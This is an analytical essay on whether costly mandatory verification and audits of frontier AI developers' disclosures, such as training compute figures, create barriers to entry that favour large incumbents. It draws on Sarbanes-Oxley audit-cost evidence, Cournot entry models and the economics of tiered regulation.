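# Whether costly disclosure verification entrenches large AI incumbents

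## Disclosure, verification and market entry

Disclosure verification is a check by an outside party that a company's disclosures are accurate. Governments have long required it of companies that sell shares to the public, and a few have begun to require it of companies that develop advanced AI. It could be used to track the concentration of AI power, meaning control by very few people or organizations over the most capable AI or the means to build it. Verification could also increase that concentration, because it costs money, and an amount that a large company can easily pay may be more than a small one can afford.

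Suppose a regulator wants to know which companies control the most computing power and which have the strongest AI models. It can't rely on the companies' own reports, because a company just above a legal threshold has a reason to report a low figure, a company courting investors has a reason to report a high one, and a regulator with no access to the data centers can't tell whether either figure is true. To get accurate figures, the regulator requires every developer to hire an outside auditor. The largest developer can pay for the audit without changing its plans. A rival with forty employees has to choose between the audit and its next training run, and may end up selling itself to the largest developer, leaving the market with one fewer competitor.

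Some supporters of verification acknowledge this risk. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, warn that verification without adequate restraint could hinder innovation and centralize information and power. One of their safeguards is to check only very large uses of computing power, on the order of thousands of AI chips running for months. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that audits will always cost something, so if only some developers take part, the responsible ones bear a cost that the careless ones avoid. That is a reason to want wide participation, and therefore a reason against exempting small companies.

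### Four ways to treat one number

Suppose a company reports using 10^25 operations, or single arithmetic steps, to train its largest model. This total, usually called training compute, is a common rough measure of a model's scale. The company discloses the figure by publishing it or sending it to a regulator, but only the company vouches for it. California's 2025 frontier AI law also starts from disclosure by companies, though mainly about risk. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design and disclose their own risk practices while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims.

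Verification means confirming whether a specific claim is true, and Brundage and colleagues use a training compute figure as an example. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that chips often repeat operations during training to save memory, so a run declared as 10^25 operations may have taken 1.5 times as many. A company could honestly report either number, so the checker has to know which one the rule requires. US rules usually define a frontier developer as a company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold Illinois uses, according to the law firm Cooley's summary, *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). With the same amount of repetition, a run declared at 0.8 × 10^26 operations would have used 1.2 × 10^26, so the choice of count could decide whether the law covers the company.

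Confirming the declared run also doesn't show whether the company trained something else without disclosing it. Baker and colleagues distinguish checking that declared uses of computing power are what the company says they are from checking that no undeclared uses exist. One way to check for undeclared uses is compute accounting. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes how the developer accounts for every workload that ran in its data centers and shows that the operations add up to the centers' total capacity.

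In a hypothetical case, a company's data center can perform 5 × 10^25 operations in three months. The company declares 1 × 10^25 for training and 3.5 × 10^25 for answering customers' requests, which leaves 0.5 × 10^25 unexplained. Repeated operations in the declared training run, idle chips, or a secret training run half the size of the declared one could each account for the gap. To tell these apart, the checker has to examine the workloads themselves, for instance by re-running part of them, and that takes access, skilled people and computing power.

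An audit is broader than verification. As Brundage and colleagues define it, a qualified party methodically reviews evidence about an organization's practices, records, technology and claims, then gives assurance that the organization's statements are accurate, that it meets applicable standards, or both. An auditor of the company above might verify the 10^25 figure, and would also ask who compiled it, which logs they used and whether the company followed its own rules before the training run began.

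How much an auditor checks depends on the depth of the audit. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels. At the lowest, which takes a few weeks to a few months, the auditor relies heavily on the company's statements, and outsiders will probably have to take claims about computing use on trust. At the next level, the auditor sees records of how the company allocated its computing power but could still miss an undisclosed training run. The third level involves several years of continuous monitoring and could catch most large hidden runs if compute accounting works well enough. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that level not yet feasible. A regulator who orders "an audit" may therefore receive a report in which nobody has checked the computing figure. Since costs rise with depth, the audits most useful for tracking who holds computing power are also likely to be the hardest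 for a small company to afford.

Auditor attestation is narrower. It is an outside auditor's formal opinion on a company's own assessment of its internal controls. In the computing example, management would first state that its procedures for recording computing use are effective. The auditor would then test those procedures and give an opinion on whether they are effective. The opinion concerns the procedures rather than any single figure they produce, such as the 10^25 figure, which could be wrong despite good records or right by luck despite poor ones.

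AI policy does not yet use words such as "assessment", "audit" and "verification" consistently. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) groups assessing, evaluating, auditing and verifying as closely related practices, and calls effective assessment an open technical and policy challenge. Some proposals would give the work to an independent verification organization, a private body that government licenses or recognizes to assess AI developers. Two laws that both call for "independent assessment" could therefore require very different amounts of work, at very different costs.

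### The Sarbanes-Oxley precedent

The main precedent for costly, compulsory verification is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an American financial law. Beginning in 2001, major failures of financial reporting at public companies, including Enron and WorldCom, led to corrected accounts and bankruptcies that hurt thousands of shareholders and employees, according to *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. President Bush signed the law on July 30, 2002. Its purpose, as stated in Congress' *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* (2002), is to protect investors "by improving the accuracy and reliability of corporate disclosures". Section 404(a) requires management to state in each annual report that it is responsible for adequate internal controls over financial reporting, and to assess whether those controls were effective at year-end.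 Section 404(b) requires the company's outside auditor to attest to that assessment.

Internal controls are the procedures that prevent or catch errors and fraud in the accounts, such as a rule that the employee who approves a payment cannot also record it. *A Layperson’s Guide to Internal Control Over Financial Reporting (ICFR)*, published by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the Act set up to supervise auditors, also includes the ethical tone that top managers set. If managers find even one material weakness, a flaw serious enough that a significant error could go undetected, they cannot call the controls effective.

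Section 404(b) forbids auditors to treat the attestation as a separate engagement, which affects nearly all the evidence about its cost. Auditors do the work together with the annual audit and usually send one bill. GAO notes that companies' records therefore rarely show the price of the attestation alone. Researchers have to infer it, often by comparing the total audit fees of companies that need the attestation with those of companies that do not.

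They can make that comparison because the duty no longer falls on everyone. All public companies must carry out the Section 404(a) assessment. An exempt company is a public company that need not obtain the Section 404(b) attestation, and there are several ways to be one:

- In 2010 Congress permanently exempted companies with a public float under $75 million. Public float is the market value of the shares that outside investors hold.
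- In 2012 it exempted "emerging growth companies" for up to five years. The revenue ceiling was $1 billion at the time, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*, and GAO puts it at $1.235 billion in 2025.
- In 2020 the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal securities regulator, exempted companies with less than $100 million in revenue and a float under $700 million.

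Opinion on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act is still divided. GAO found that compliance is proportionally more burdensome for smaller companies. Cunningham (2025), in testimony to a House subcommittee, called the Act a prompt and effective response to scandal that has since "ossified into a costly compliance architecture", and said that a reassessment, especially of Section 404(b), was overdue. Brundage and colleagues think financial auditing offers perhaps the richest set of analogies for AI, including its failures. They cite Enron, which was audited, as a case of what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. AI auditors could easily end up in that position because there are few frontier developers to audit.

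### From a heavy bill to a protected market

A regressive cost takes a larger share of a small firm's resources than of a large firm's. If an audit costs every company $1 million, a company with $20 million in revenue pays 5 percent of its revenue, and one with $20 billion pays 0.005 percent. A barrier to entry is a cost or rule that keeps new firms from competing with established ones. Many regressive costs are not barriers. A $200 license that both a single café and a national chain have to buy is regressive, but it deters hardly anyone from opening a café.

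Entrenchment is a lasting advantage that established firms gain because rivals are kept out, driven out or slowed. If an audit delays a new developer's model by two months and the developer then competes as it would have anyway, established firms gain only those two months. But the advantage could last for years if the audit leads investors to stop funding new developers.

Scaled duties are legal duties that grow heavier with a firm's size, by steps or gradually, and they are the usual remedy for regressive costs. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act contains both kinds. The attestation works by steps: a company owes nothing under Section 404(b) until it crosses a line, and then owes the whole attestation. The fee that public companies pay toward the Oversight Board's budget works gradually. Each company's share is

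company's share = total due × (company's average market value ÷ combined average market value of all paying companies)

so a company worth a hundred times as much as another pays a hundred times as much, and relative to market value the fee is not regressive at all. An auditor's bill does not follow such a formula, since it depends on hours of work. Lawmakers who want to spare small companies have therefore tended to use steps, and a step leaves everyone below it unchecked. That may be harmless in accounting. It is less obviously harmless when the purpose is to find out who holds computing power, because a company with little revenue can control a great deal of it.

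### What the evidence has to answer

In principle, invoices can show whether the cost is regressive, if we divide what each company pays by its size. But the result depends on how size is measured. A young AI company may have almost no revenue and billions of dollars from investors, so the same audit looks ruinous relative to its revenue and trivial relative to its capital. Financial regulators have faced this problem before. According to GAO, the 2020 exemption was designed with companies such as biotechnology firms in mind, which can have a large public float for years before they sell anything.

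A heavier burden on small firms does not show that any of them left the market, stayed out of it or grew more slowly. To show that, a researcher needs to know what the same firms would have done without the rule. Sarbanes-Oxley's duties apply to companies with public investors, so a company that leaves the stock market to avoid Section 404 can keep selling the same products to the same customers, and competition in its industry may not change. Verification might even help newcomers. Brundage and colleagues argue that developers who pass rigorous audits gain an advantage with cautious buyers such as governments. An unknown company probably has more to gain from passing an audit than a famous one does, provided it can afford the audit.

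It is unclear whether the finding carries over to AI. Accountants work from settled standards, while specialists still disagree about how to measure what an AI system can do, so early AI audits could cost more and be less predictable than financial ones. But anyone who trains a model at the legal threshold has already paid for an enormous amount of computing, and an audit fee may be too small by comparison to keep anyone out. Studies of Sarbanes-Oxley can also average over thousands of firms, where an average effect close to zero would be reassuring. Frontier AI has so few companies that losing one serious competitor could matter a great deal.

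Economic theory shows when a fixed cost should reduce the number of competitors, but not whether a particular audit costs enough to do so. Two decades of Sarbanes-Oxley records and studies are most informative about the size of the burden. They are also useful on who competes, subject to the complication about stock markets. Research on bank audits and privacy law helps to show whether the pattern holds outside securities law. AI audit laws and estimates of audit prices concern AI directly, but the estimates are forecasts.

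Direct evidence is scarce because compulsory AI audits have barely begun. In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of large frontier developers, but the requirement doesn't take effect until January 1, 2028, according to the law firm Skadden's summary, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that frontier AI auditing, in their full sense of the term, did not yet exist. In November Ziosi listed a stronger system for evaluating AI among the things California still needed to build. Nobody can yet observe how a compulsory audit affects a small frontier developer, so most of the case on either side rests on analogy.

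## How a fixed audit cost can change the number of competitors

Part of the work in an audit grows with the company, because a larger company has more records to test. Another part barely changes. Every company has to find out what the rule requires, build a system for keeping the records and train people to use it. The legal scholar Steven Bradford, in *Does Size Matter* (2004), splits the cost of a regulation into a fixed part and a variable part, and divides both by the size of the firm:

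average cost = fixed cost ÷ size + variable cost ÷ size

A fixed audit cost is regressive because it shrinks relative to a firm's size as the firm grows. Most of the studies that Bradford reviewed support this. A small firm can sometimes avoid part of the cost by buying from a specialist who spreads the setup work over many clients, as American sellers of standardized pension plans did for small employers. AI auditors might eventually do the same, but they would need settled methods to reuse.

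Compliance can cost a small firm a much larger share of its turnover than it costs a large firm, and still be a small share. In *Reducing the Regulatory Burden*, a staff paper of Australia's Industry Commission, Bickerdyke and Lattimore (1997) cite a study that found collecting income tax from employees' pay cost the smallest firms about 0.64 percent of turnover and the largest 0.01 percent. They put the average small firm's total disadvantage from compliance costs at around 1 percent of turnover, and thought it unlikely to affect the typical small firm's competitive position much. Whether a cost of that size drives any firm out of the market depends on the profit margin of the least profitable firm.

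### A market with room for four firms

In a model of free entry, firms join a market as long as they expect a profit and leave if they expect a loss. Suppose the price is P = a − Q, where Q is the total amount all firms sell, so each extra unit lowers the price by one. Each unit costs c to make, and each firm pays a fixed cost K to be in the market. Under Cournot competition, a standard model of rivalry among a few firms, each firm picks the quantity that earns it the most, given what the others sell.

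A firm that sells one more unit gains the margin P − c on it, but also lowers the price of the q units it already sells. It therefore stops expanding where P − c = q. With n equal firms, Q = nq, which gives q = (a − c)/(n + 1). Since the margin also equals q, each firm's profit is

profit = (a − c)² ÷ (n + 1)² − K

Suppose a − c = 100 and the fixed cost K is 350. With four firms, each earns 400 before the fixed cost and 50 after it. A fifth firm would reduce each firm's earnings before the fixed cost to 278, which is less than 350, so it stays out. Now suppose a compulsory audit adds the same cost for every firm.

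| Audit cost | Firms that survive | Profit of each | Price above marginal cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 50 | 20 |
| 20 | 4 | 30 | 20 |
| 100 | 3 | 175 | 25 |
| 250 | 3 | 25 | 25 |
| 300 | 2 | 461 | 33 |

An audit costing 20 lowers each firm's profit by 20 and changes nothing else. Firms don't pass it on to customers, because the cost is the same however much they sell. If the audit costs 100, four firms would lose 50 each, so one exits the market. The remaining three then earn 625 each before fixed costs. After paying K and the audit, each keeps 175, more than three times the 50 it kept without an audit.

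A fixed audit cost lowers every firm's profit unless it is large enough to push a competitor out, in which case the remaining firms can earn more than before, even after paying for the audit. In this market the audit must cost more than 50 to push a firm out, because each of the four firms starts with a profit of 50. If K had been 395 instead of 350, each would have started with a profit of 5, and an audit costing 10 would have pushed one out. With K at 350, the three remaining firms earn more than before if the audit costs between 50 and 225. If it costs between 225 and 275, all three stay in the market but earn less than before.

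When the audit costs 100, one firm leaves the market, sales fall from 80 units to 75, and buyers lose 387.5 in value. The three remaining firms together gain 375 and the firm that leaves loses 50, so the total loss is 62.5. The audits are justified only if the information they produce is worth at least that much.

Hviid and Olczak (2015) prove a general version of these results in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs*. Before the audit, each of the four firms can earn a profit of at most the difference between gross earnings with four firms and with five, which is 122 here, because a higher profit would attract a fifth firm. An audit just large enough to remove the fourth firm leaves each survivor with the difference between gross earnings with three firms and with four, which is 225. Wherever these differences widen as firms leave, some audit cost makes the survivors better off. They show that this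 holds in all Cournot models and in models where firms set prices for products that differ.

A firm can also profit from a rule that costs it more than it costs its rivals. Suppose one firm in the example has to pay 200 for its audit and the others 60. The fourth firm still leaves, and the firm paying 200 earns 75, up from 50.

### Where real markets differ

The firms in the example are identical, so the arithmetic doesn't show which one would leave. In practice, the firm with the least money is likely to leave, and it may not be the least efficient. Hviid and Olczak find that a firm that causes a cost increase can exclude a rival with lower production costs than its own.

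In their model, a firm that decides not to produce also avoids its fixed costs, but an AI developer can't recover what it has already spent on training. If the fourth firm has already spent the 350, it will pay 100 for the audit and stay, because it still expects to earn 400. The audit begins to affect its decisions when it considers spending another 350 on its next model, whereas a newcomer that has spent nothing yet has to take the audit into account immediately. A count of firms that shut down soon after a rule takes effect could therefore miss most of the harm.

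The example also assumes that demand stays constant. If a − c grows from 100 to 107, four firms can each pay 450 and still make a small profit. In a market growing that fast, an audit costing 100 may delay the fourth competitor by a year or so rather than exclude it permanently. The result also depends heavily on how firms compete. Hviid and Olczak recall an older result by Dasgupta and Stiglitz that if firms sell identical products and compete only on price, any fixed cost leaves a single firm, so adding an audit would not change the number.

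Finally, verification in the example does nothing except cost money. It wins no customers and reassures no investors. That is the most serious omission.

### Why a large firm might want the rule

If a costly rule can enrich the firms that survive it, those firms have a reason to ask for one. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) compares this strategy with predatory pricing, in which a large firm sells cheaply until its rivals give up. The large firm usually loses money faster than its smaller rivals do. Raising rivals' costs becomes profitable sooner, because a rival with higher costs cuts its output at once, even if it never leaves the market. One of the paper's examples is a mandatory product standard, which may exclude rivals at almost no cost to the dominant firm.

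Salop and Scheffman show that raising rivals' costs is profitable for a dominant firm if, at its original output, the price it can charge rises by more than its average cost. Suppose an audit costs every firm 1,000. A dominant firm selling 10,000 units pays 0.10 per unit, and a rival selling 200 units pays 5. If enough small rivals leave for the price to rise by 1, the dominant firm gains 9,000 after paying for its own audit. The price rises more when customers are less willing to cut their purchases.

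A rule that applies equally to every firm can still have this effect. Salop and Scheffman cite Oliver Williamson's analysis of an American mining case, in which an industry-wide wage contract raised costs more for small, labor-intensive firms than for large, mechanized ones.

George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) had already claimed, much more broadly, that industries usually obtain the regulation they live under and that it mainly benefits them. Stigler argued that an industry with political influence would seek rules rather than cash because a subsidy attracts new firms, which then share it, whereas control over entry keeps them out. He proposed that any industry with enough political power will try to control entry. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. The number of federally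 licensed motor carriers in operation fell from about 21,000 in 1944 to about 16,000 in 1959, even though the freight that truckers carried grew immensely.

Of Stigler's examples, the closest parallel to an audit rule is a technical standard, the state limits on truck weights. In the early 1930s Texas and Louisiana limited trucks to a 7,000-pound load if they served two or more railroad stations, and so competed with the railroad, but allowed 14,000 pounds if they served only one. Across the states, weight limits tended to be stricter where trucks posed a greater threat to railroads. His evidence on occupational licensing was weaker. More than half of the relationships he tested were statistically insignificant, and he said the results were not robust.

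Stigler's theory has trouble explaining where new rules come from. Industries have fought new regulation too often for all of it to be something they obtained for themselves, according to a fiftieth-anniversary essay in ProMarket (2021). Stigler also expected small firms to have more influence in politics than in the market. When the government rationed oil imports in 1959, it gave the smallest refiners quotas worth 11.4 percent of their daily input, and the largest 3.8 percent. By the same reasoning, an audit law might include generous exemptions for small companies, as roughly happened with Section 404(b).

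### When lighter rules for small firms are efficient

Brock and Evans (1985) examined such exemptions in *The Economics of Regulatory Tiering*, where "tiering" means scaled duties. In their model, a regulator taxes firms for harm they cause to others, and collecting the tax creates paperwork for both the firm and the regulator. Firms differ in their access to a scarce resource such as managerial talent. If the paperwork costs small firms proportionally more, a tiered rule can make some people better off than a uniform one would without making anyone worse off, but only under certain circumstances. They also found that existing tiers could be improved.

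Bradford's simpler version puts a number on the threshold. If the variable cost and the public benefit of a rule both rise in proportion to size, then regulators should exempt every firm smaller than

fixed cost ÷ (benefit per unit of size − variable cost per unit of size)

Suppose an audit has a fixed cost of $1 million and a variable cost of 0.1 percent of the firm's revenue, and its public benefit is 0.6 percent of that revenue. The threshold is then $200 million in revenue, and auditing a smaller firm costs more than the public gains from it.

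The legal scholar Richard Pierce objects that small firms cause more than their share of the harm. Bradford replies that this would change the threshold but not remove it, because the benefit still falls to zero as firms shrink while the fixed cost stays the same. His reply requires a measure of size that tracks the harm, and revenue may be a poor measure if the purpose is to find out who controls computing power.

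*Optimal Regulation with Exemptions (2019)* points out that exemptions may also move harmful activity to exempt firms. Bickerdyke and Lattimore describe a case in which an exemption makes small firms cheaper, so production shifts to them and total harm rises because large firms were the cleaner producers. They think tiering is most likely to be worthwhile where a uniform rule would leave a few large firms dominant, or where small firms sell something that large firms can't easily replace.

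Tiering may also shift the burden to medium-sized firms. *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, by Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, found that firms with around 500 employees bear the heaviest compliance costs. The Regulatory Review's *Estimating the Impact of Regulation on Business* puts these costs at 47 percent more than those of small firms and 18 percent more than those of large ones. A Cato Institute research brief on the study (2024) attributes this partly to tiers that shield small firms and partly to fixed costs, which large firms spread by concentrating the work among specialists. The figures exclude payments to outside accountants, so they don't capture audit fees directly. But medium-sized firms are often the most likely to challenge the leaders, and a full audit requirement that starts at that size would add to their costs just as they become potential challengers.

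### How verification could help newcomers

Buyers who can't check a company's claims tend to favor companies they know. Suppose three established firms share the market in the example, each earning 275, and customers will pay 5 less for an unknown firm's product because they don't trust its claims. If the unknown firm entered, it would earn 256 before its fixed cost of 350, so it stays out. If a verified report costing 20 removes the customers' doubts, the newcomer can enter and earn 30 after both costs. The market goes from three firms to four, and the price falls.

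If the report costs 100, the newcomer would lose 50 even if its customers fully trusted it. Being believed therefore doesn't remove the problem of cost, but it does change who wants the audit. If every firm has to buy the 20-unit report, the established firms' profits fall from 275 to 30, so they would have good reason to oppose the requirement.

Investors may respond as customers do. An audit costing 60 would push out the fourth firm in the original market, since it has only 50 to spare. But if lenders charge the firm less because its accounts are verified, and its fixed cost falls from 350 to 320, it earns 20 after paying for the audit and stays. The Sarbanes-Oxley exemptions offer some evidence on whether audits lower the cost of capital.

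This argument supports making audits available more than making them compulsory, since a newcomer that expects to gain from an audit can buy one. Compulsory audits have an added benefit if buyers don't trust voluntary reports, which is a reasonable worry in AI. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, note that companies can negotiate which data and measures an auditor examines and what the auditor may publish. A common rule would make companies' reports comparable.

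Burnat and Davidson also give a reason to expect less from the signal. In their model, an AI company sells to a customer that requires a minimum level of auditability. The company does no more than meet the minimum, because going further costs money, exposes it to penalties and brings no extra sales. A newcomer could use such an audit to show that it meets the minimum, but would gain no customers by exceeding it. The model has only one seller, so it can't show whether a verified newcomer would win customers from an established firm. Burnat and Davidson find that customers with high switching costs monitor less. Such customers are unlikely to leave for a newcomer just because it passed an audit.

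Lawmakers can also place the duty on large firms alone. This handicaps incumbents, but a purely fixed fee may do little for their rivals. In the market with four firms, charging three of them 20 each lowers their profits to 30 each and leaves the exempt firm's profit at 50, because sales and the price do not change. The exempt firm gains if the duty raises the large firms' cost per unit, for example through continuous monitoring that grows with use. If the duty adds 2 to their unit costs, they earn about 19 each and the exempt firm earns about 99. Delays to the large firms' new products could have a similar effect.

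Small firms have sought laws of this kind, including the Robinson-Patman Act, an American law they wanted as protection against chain stores. Thomas Ross, in a study Bradford cites, found that the Act's passage hurt the larger grocery chains more than others.

### Observations that would separate the explanations

Established firms' profits are probably the most informative measure of an audit's effect on competition. If the audit only adds a cost, their profits should fall slightly and prices should not change. If it excludes rivals, profits and prices should both rise. If it makes newcomers credible, or burdens only large firms, established firms should lose profit while smaller rivals gain sales. Share prices of publicly traded firms could show the expected change in profits early, on days when lawmakers unexpectedly strengthen or weaken the rule.

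If many exempt companies buy the audit anyway, it must be worth more to them than it costs, but if they hold down their growth to stay below the threshold, it must be worth less. Researchers would also have to look at how many new companies find funding, and whether fewer do so where the full duty applies from the start, because counting exits misses companies that were never founded.

Lobbying is harder to interpret. A large company that supports a uniform duty and opposes exemptions for small rivals is doing what Stigler would predict, but it may also believe the checks are necessary, or already pay for similar ones and want its competitors to pay too. Opposition from large companies would be somewhat stronger evidence, and would count against the exclusion account, because under that account they should profit from the rule.

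All of these observations need a comparison with similar firms that the rule does not cover. Bradford warns that studies comparing an industry before and after a regulation cannot easily separate the regulation's effects from other changes, and often lack good data on the smallest firms. Companies answering surveys have a political reason to overstate their costs. Existing exemptions can also make results misleading. Brock and Evans, in a later study of pollution rules that Bradford discusses, found no substantial cost disadvantage for small firms, and suggested the reason was that formal exemptions and lenient enforcement had already spared them.

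## What Sarbanes-Oxley audits cost small and large companies

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) far underestimated what Section 404 would cost companies. In its final rule (Federal Register, 2003), it estimated that management's assessment would cost an average of about $91,000 per company per year. It expected each annual report to take 383 hours of work, with the company's own staff doing three-quarters of it at $200 an hour and outside professionals doing the rest at $300. The 383 hours were a three-year average. The SEC assumed that the work would fall by 75 percent after the first year, which implies about 766 hours in the first year and 192 in each of the next two.

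The SEC also assumed that the burden would rise in proportion to a company's size. If that had been right, the cost would not have been regressive. The SEC's estimate left out the auditor attestation, because the PCAOB would set the standards for that work, and indirect costs such as companies deciding not to sell shares to the public. Eight commenters thought an earlier version of the estimate was much too low, and one of them, Intel, said it was too low by a factor of at least 100. The SEC revised its figures in response but acknowledged that it had little data.

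Financial Executives International (FEI), a business group, surveyed 217 public companies in March 2005 about their first year under Section 404. The companies had spent an average of $4.36 million, according to Euromoney's *Survey finds SOx compliance costs exceed estimates*. Of that, $1.34 million was for staff time, $1.72 million for consultants, software and other vendors, and $1.30 million for attestation fees. FEI had estimated $1.94 million in January 2004 and $3.14 million that July.

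Survey averages like these are not directly comparable with the $91,000, though critics of Section 404 often set them side by side. FEI's companies had average revenue of $5 billion, and their costs included the attestation. Hours make a fairer comparison than dollars. FEI valued staff time at $50 an hour, so $1.34 million represents nearly 27,000 hours. The SEC had received estimates in the thousands of hours for some large companies, and nothing in its rule suggests that it expected tens of thousands. Even so, $4.36 million is only about 0.09 percent of $5 billion in revenue.

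For smaller companies the forecast was probably further off. *Sarbanes-Oxley and Small Business* (Sullivan 2007) cites a later FEI survey that found average costs of $935,000 among companies below the $75 million line. The SEC had expected small companies to pay less than its $91,000 average. However, Sullivan headed a federal office that represents small businesses. Most companies below the line also did not yet have to comply, so the ones that reported costs may have been unusual.

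### Audit fees by company size in 2003 and 2004

Audit fees are better evidence than survey answers because companies must report them to the SEC. In April 2006 GAO compared fees for 2003, before Section 404 took effect, with those for 2004, when the first companies filed reports on their internal controls. It grouped companies by market capitalization, the value of all their shares. The percentages in the table are median audit fees as a share of revenue.

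| Market capitalization ($ million) | 2003, all companies | 2004, no control report | 2004, control report filed | Companies that filed a control report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 75 | 0.64% | 0.79% | 1.14% | 66 of 2,263 |
| 75–250 | 0.29% | 0.35% | 0.56% | 520 of 1,188 |
| 250–500 | 0.18% | 0.26% | 0.40% | 376 of 641 |
| 500–700 | 0.15% | 0.20% | 0.30% | 184 of 309 |
| 700–1,000 | 0.13% | 0.12% | 0.25% | 183 of 283 |
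| Over 1,000 | 0.07% | 0.07% | 0.13% | 927 of 1,342 |

In 2003, the smallest companies already spent about nine times as large a share of their revenue on audits as the largest did. *Do Benefits of Sarbanes-Oxley Justify the Costs?*, a RAND Corporation research brief (Gates and Leuschner, 2007), concludes that the disparity existed before the Act and increased after it. The brief takes its figures by company size from GAO, so it doesn't independently confirm GAO's finding.

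For companies that filed control reports, the gap grew from 0.57 to 1.01 percentage points. As a ratio it barely moved, from 9.1 to 8.8, because audit fees roughly doubled relative to revenue at companies of every size. GAO noted this too. Percentage points are more useful for judging who can stay in business, since profit margins are also a percentage of revenue. If a company earns a margin of 2 percent, an extra half point in audit fees takes a quarter of its profit, while an extra 0.06 points, the rise for the largest companies, takes 3 percent.

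Section 404 did not cause the whole increase. Among the smallest companies, the median also rose for those that filed no control report, from 0.64 to 0.79 percent. GAO mentions other reasons for higher fees, including the new oversight of audit firms, stricter documentation rules and legal risk. Comparing companies within 2004 removes some of these other effects. Small companies that filed a control report that year paid 0.35 percentage points more than those that did not, and the difference for the largest companies was 0.06 percentage points.

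The figure for the smallest companies is the least reliable in the table. Only 66 of the 2,263 had filed control reports. Some of those had volunteered, and others may have been above the SEC's threshold when it applied, then shrunk below it by the end of the year. The disparity was smaller, though still significant, when GAO divided fees by market capitalization instead of revenue.

*Small and large firm regulatory costs* (Millar and Wade Bowen, 2011) reached a similar conclusion by comparing the audit fees of 150 large and 150 small companies, controlling for other influences on fees. Fees rose for both groups, but the cost burden increased more for the small companies.

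### How costs changed after the first year

Some of the early expense came from haste. The PCAOB did not issue its standard for auditing internal controls until March 2004, and the SEC approved it in June, when the first reporting year was already under way. Auditors interpreted the standard inconsistently and had too few people trained to apply it. Many companies were documenting their controls for the first time, although a 1977 law already required them to have controls. A new system of AI audits could well start under similar conditions, so the first-year figures may be a better guide to its early costs than later figures.

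Costs then fell. A survey by the consulting firm CRA, reported in *Compliance Week*, projected that costs would fall in the second year from $7.3 million to $4.3 million for companies worth more than $700 million, and from $1.5 million to $900,000 for companies worth between $75 million and $700 million. The average cost in FEI's survey was $3.8 million in fiscal 2005, down 16.3 percent, according to PLANSPONSOR's *SOX Compliance Costs Less in Second Year* (2006). By fiscal 2007 it had dropped to $1.7 million, though FEI warned, according to *CFO*, that different companies answered each year.

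Regulators tried to speed up the decline in 2007. The PCAOB replaced its standard with one that required fewer procedures, and the SEC issued guidance for managers. The SEC (2009) then surveyed financial executives and found that, for companies that needed the attestation, the mean total cost of Section 404 fell from $2.87 million to $2.33 million, and the median from $1.19 million to $1.04 million. The decline was most pronounced among the larger of these companies. For those with a public float under $75 million, the mean fell from $769,000 to $690,000, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Simplifying the rules for everyone doesn't seem to have narrowed the gap much.

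The SEC's economists also found that complying with Section 404(b) cost about as much as complying with Section 404(a) alone. On that estimate, a company exempted from the attestation saves around half of its Section 404 costs but still pays the other half, mostly for staff time and outside vendors.

An exemption also leaves the ordinary financial audit in place, and that audit is regressive too. In a 2013 report, GAO calculated average audit fees as a percentage of revenue from 2005 to 2011. Exempt companies that did not buy the attestation voluntarily paid 2.93 percent in 2005 and 3.41 percent in 2011. Non-exempt companies, which had to buy it, went from 1.40 percent to 1.15 percent. The relative gap grew from about two to one to three to one while the companies on the expensive side of it were getting no attestation at all. (These are averages, which a few companies with very little revenue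 can pull up, so they are not comparable with the medians from 2003 and 2004.)

For the same report, GAO asked companies worth less than $10 billion how much of their 2012 audit bill was for the attestation. The average answer was about $350,000, or 29 percent of the bill, with a margin of error of $71,000 either way. The companies' answers were themselves approximate.

### Companies that lost their exemption

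In June 2025, GAO examined how total audit fees changed when companies lost their exemption. It used SEC data on 8,085 public companies to identify 539 that first became non-exempt in 2020, 2021 or 2022 and had not been buying the attestation voluntarily. It randomly selected 102 American companies, 34 from each year, and obtained fee data for 98.

In the year a company lost its exemption, its audit fee rose by a median of $219,000, or 13 percent. The median increase was $80,000 the year before and $47,000 the year after. People GAO interviewed explained the earlier increase by saying that exempt companies sometimes pay their auditors to examine their controls in advance, to prepare for losing the exemption. The $219,000 may therefore leave out part of the cost. The three medians add up to $346,000, but this is only a rough total because each may come from a different company.

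There is also reason to think $219,000 is too high. Companies usually lose their exemption because they have grown, and a larger company pays more for its audit whether or not it needs an attestation. GAO controlled for growth with a regression that followed the 96 companies for which it had revenue data from 2019 to 2023. It estimated that fees were 19 percent higher in non-exempt years than in exempt years, holding revenue constant and allowing for changes common to all companies in a given year. The 13 percent figure is a median change over a single year and does not adjust for growth.

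Revenue is an imperfect control because a company that buys a foreign subsidiary or adds a complicated product line may need a bigger audit before its revenue changes. The regression would then overstate how much losing the exemption raises fees. GAO also warns of selection bias, since every company in the sample changed status. Still, 19 percent is plausible given that companies had attributed 29 percent of the bill to the attestation in 2012. It is much lower than an older estimate that GAO cites for 2004 through 2007, when fees rose by more than 50 percent in the year companies became non-exempt, compared with about 8 percent for companies that were already non-exempt.

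A single company can face a much larger increase than the median. A biotechnology company told GAO that losing its exemption would double its audit fee from $500,000 to $1 million and add $400,000 in internal costs, some of them one-time. These are projections from a company with an interest in staying exempt. The median, however, describes companies with larger audit bills than this company's. If $219,000 was about 13 percent of the fee, a typical company in the sample had been paying roughly $1.7 million.

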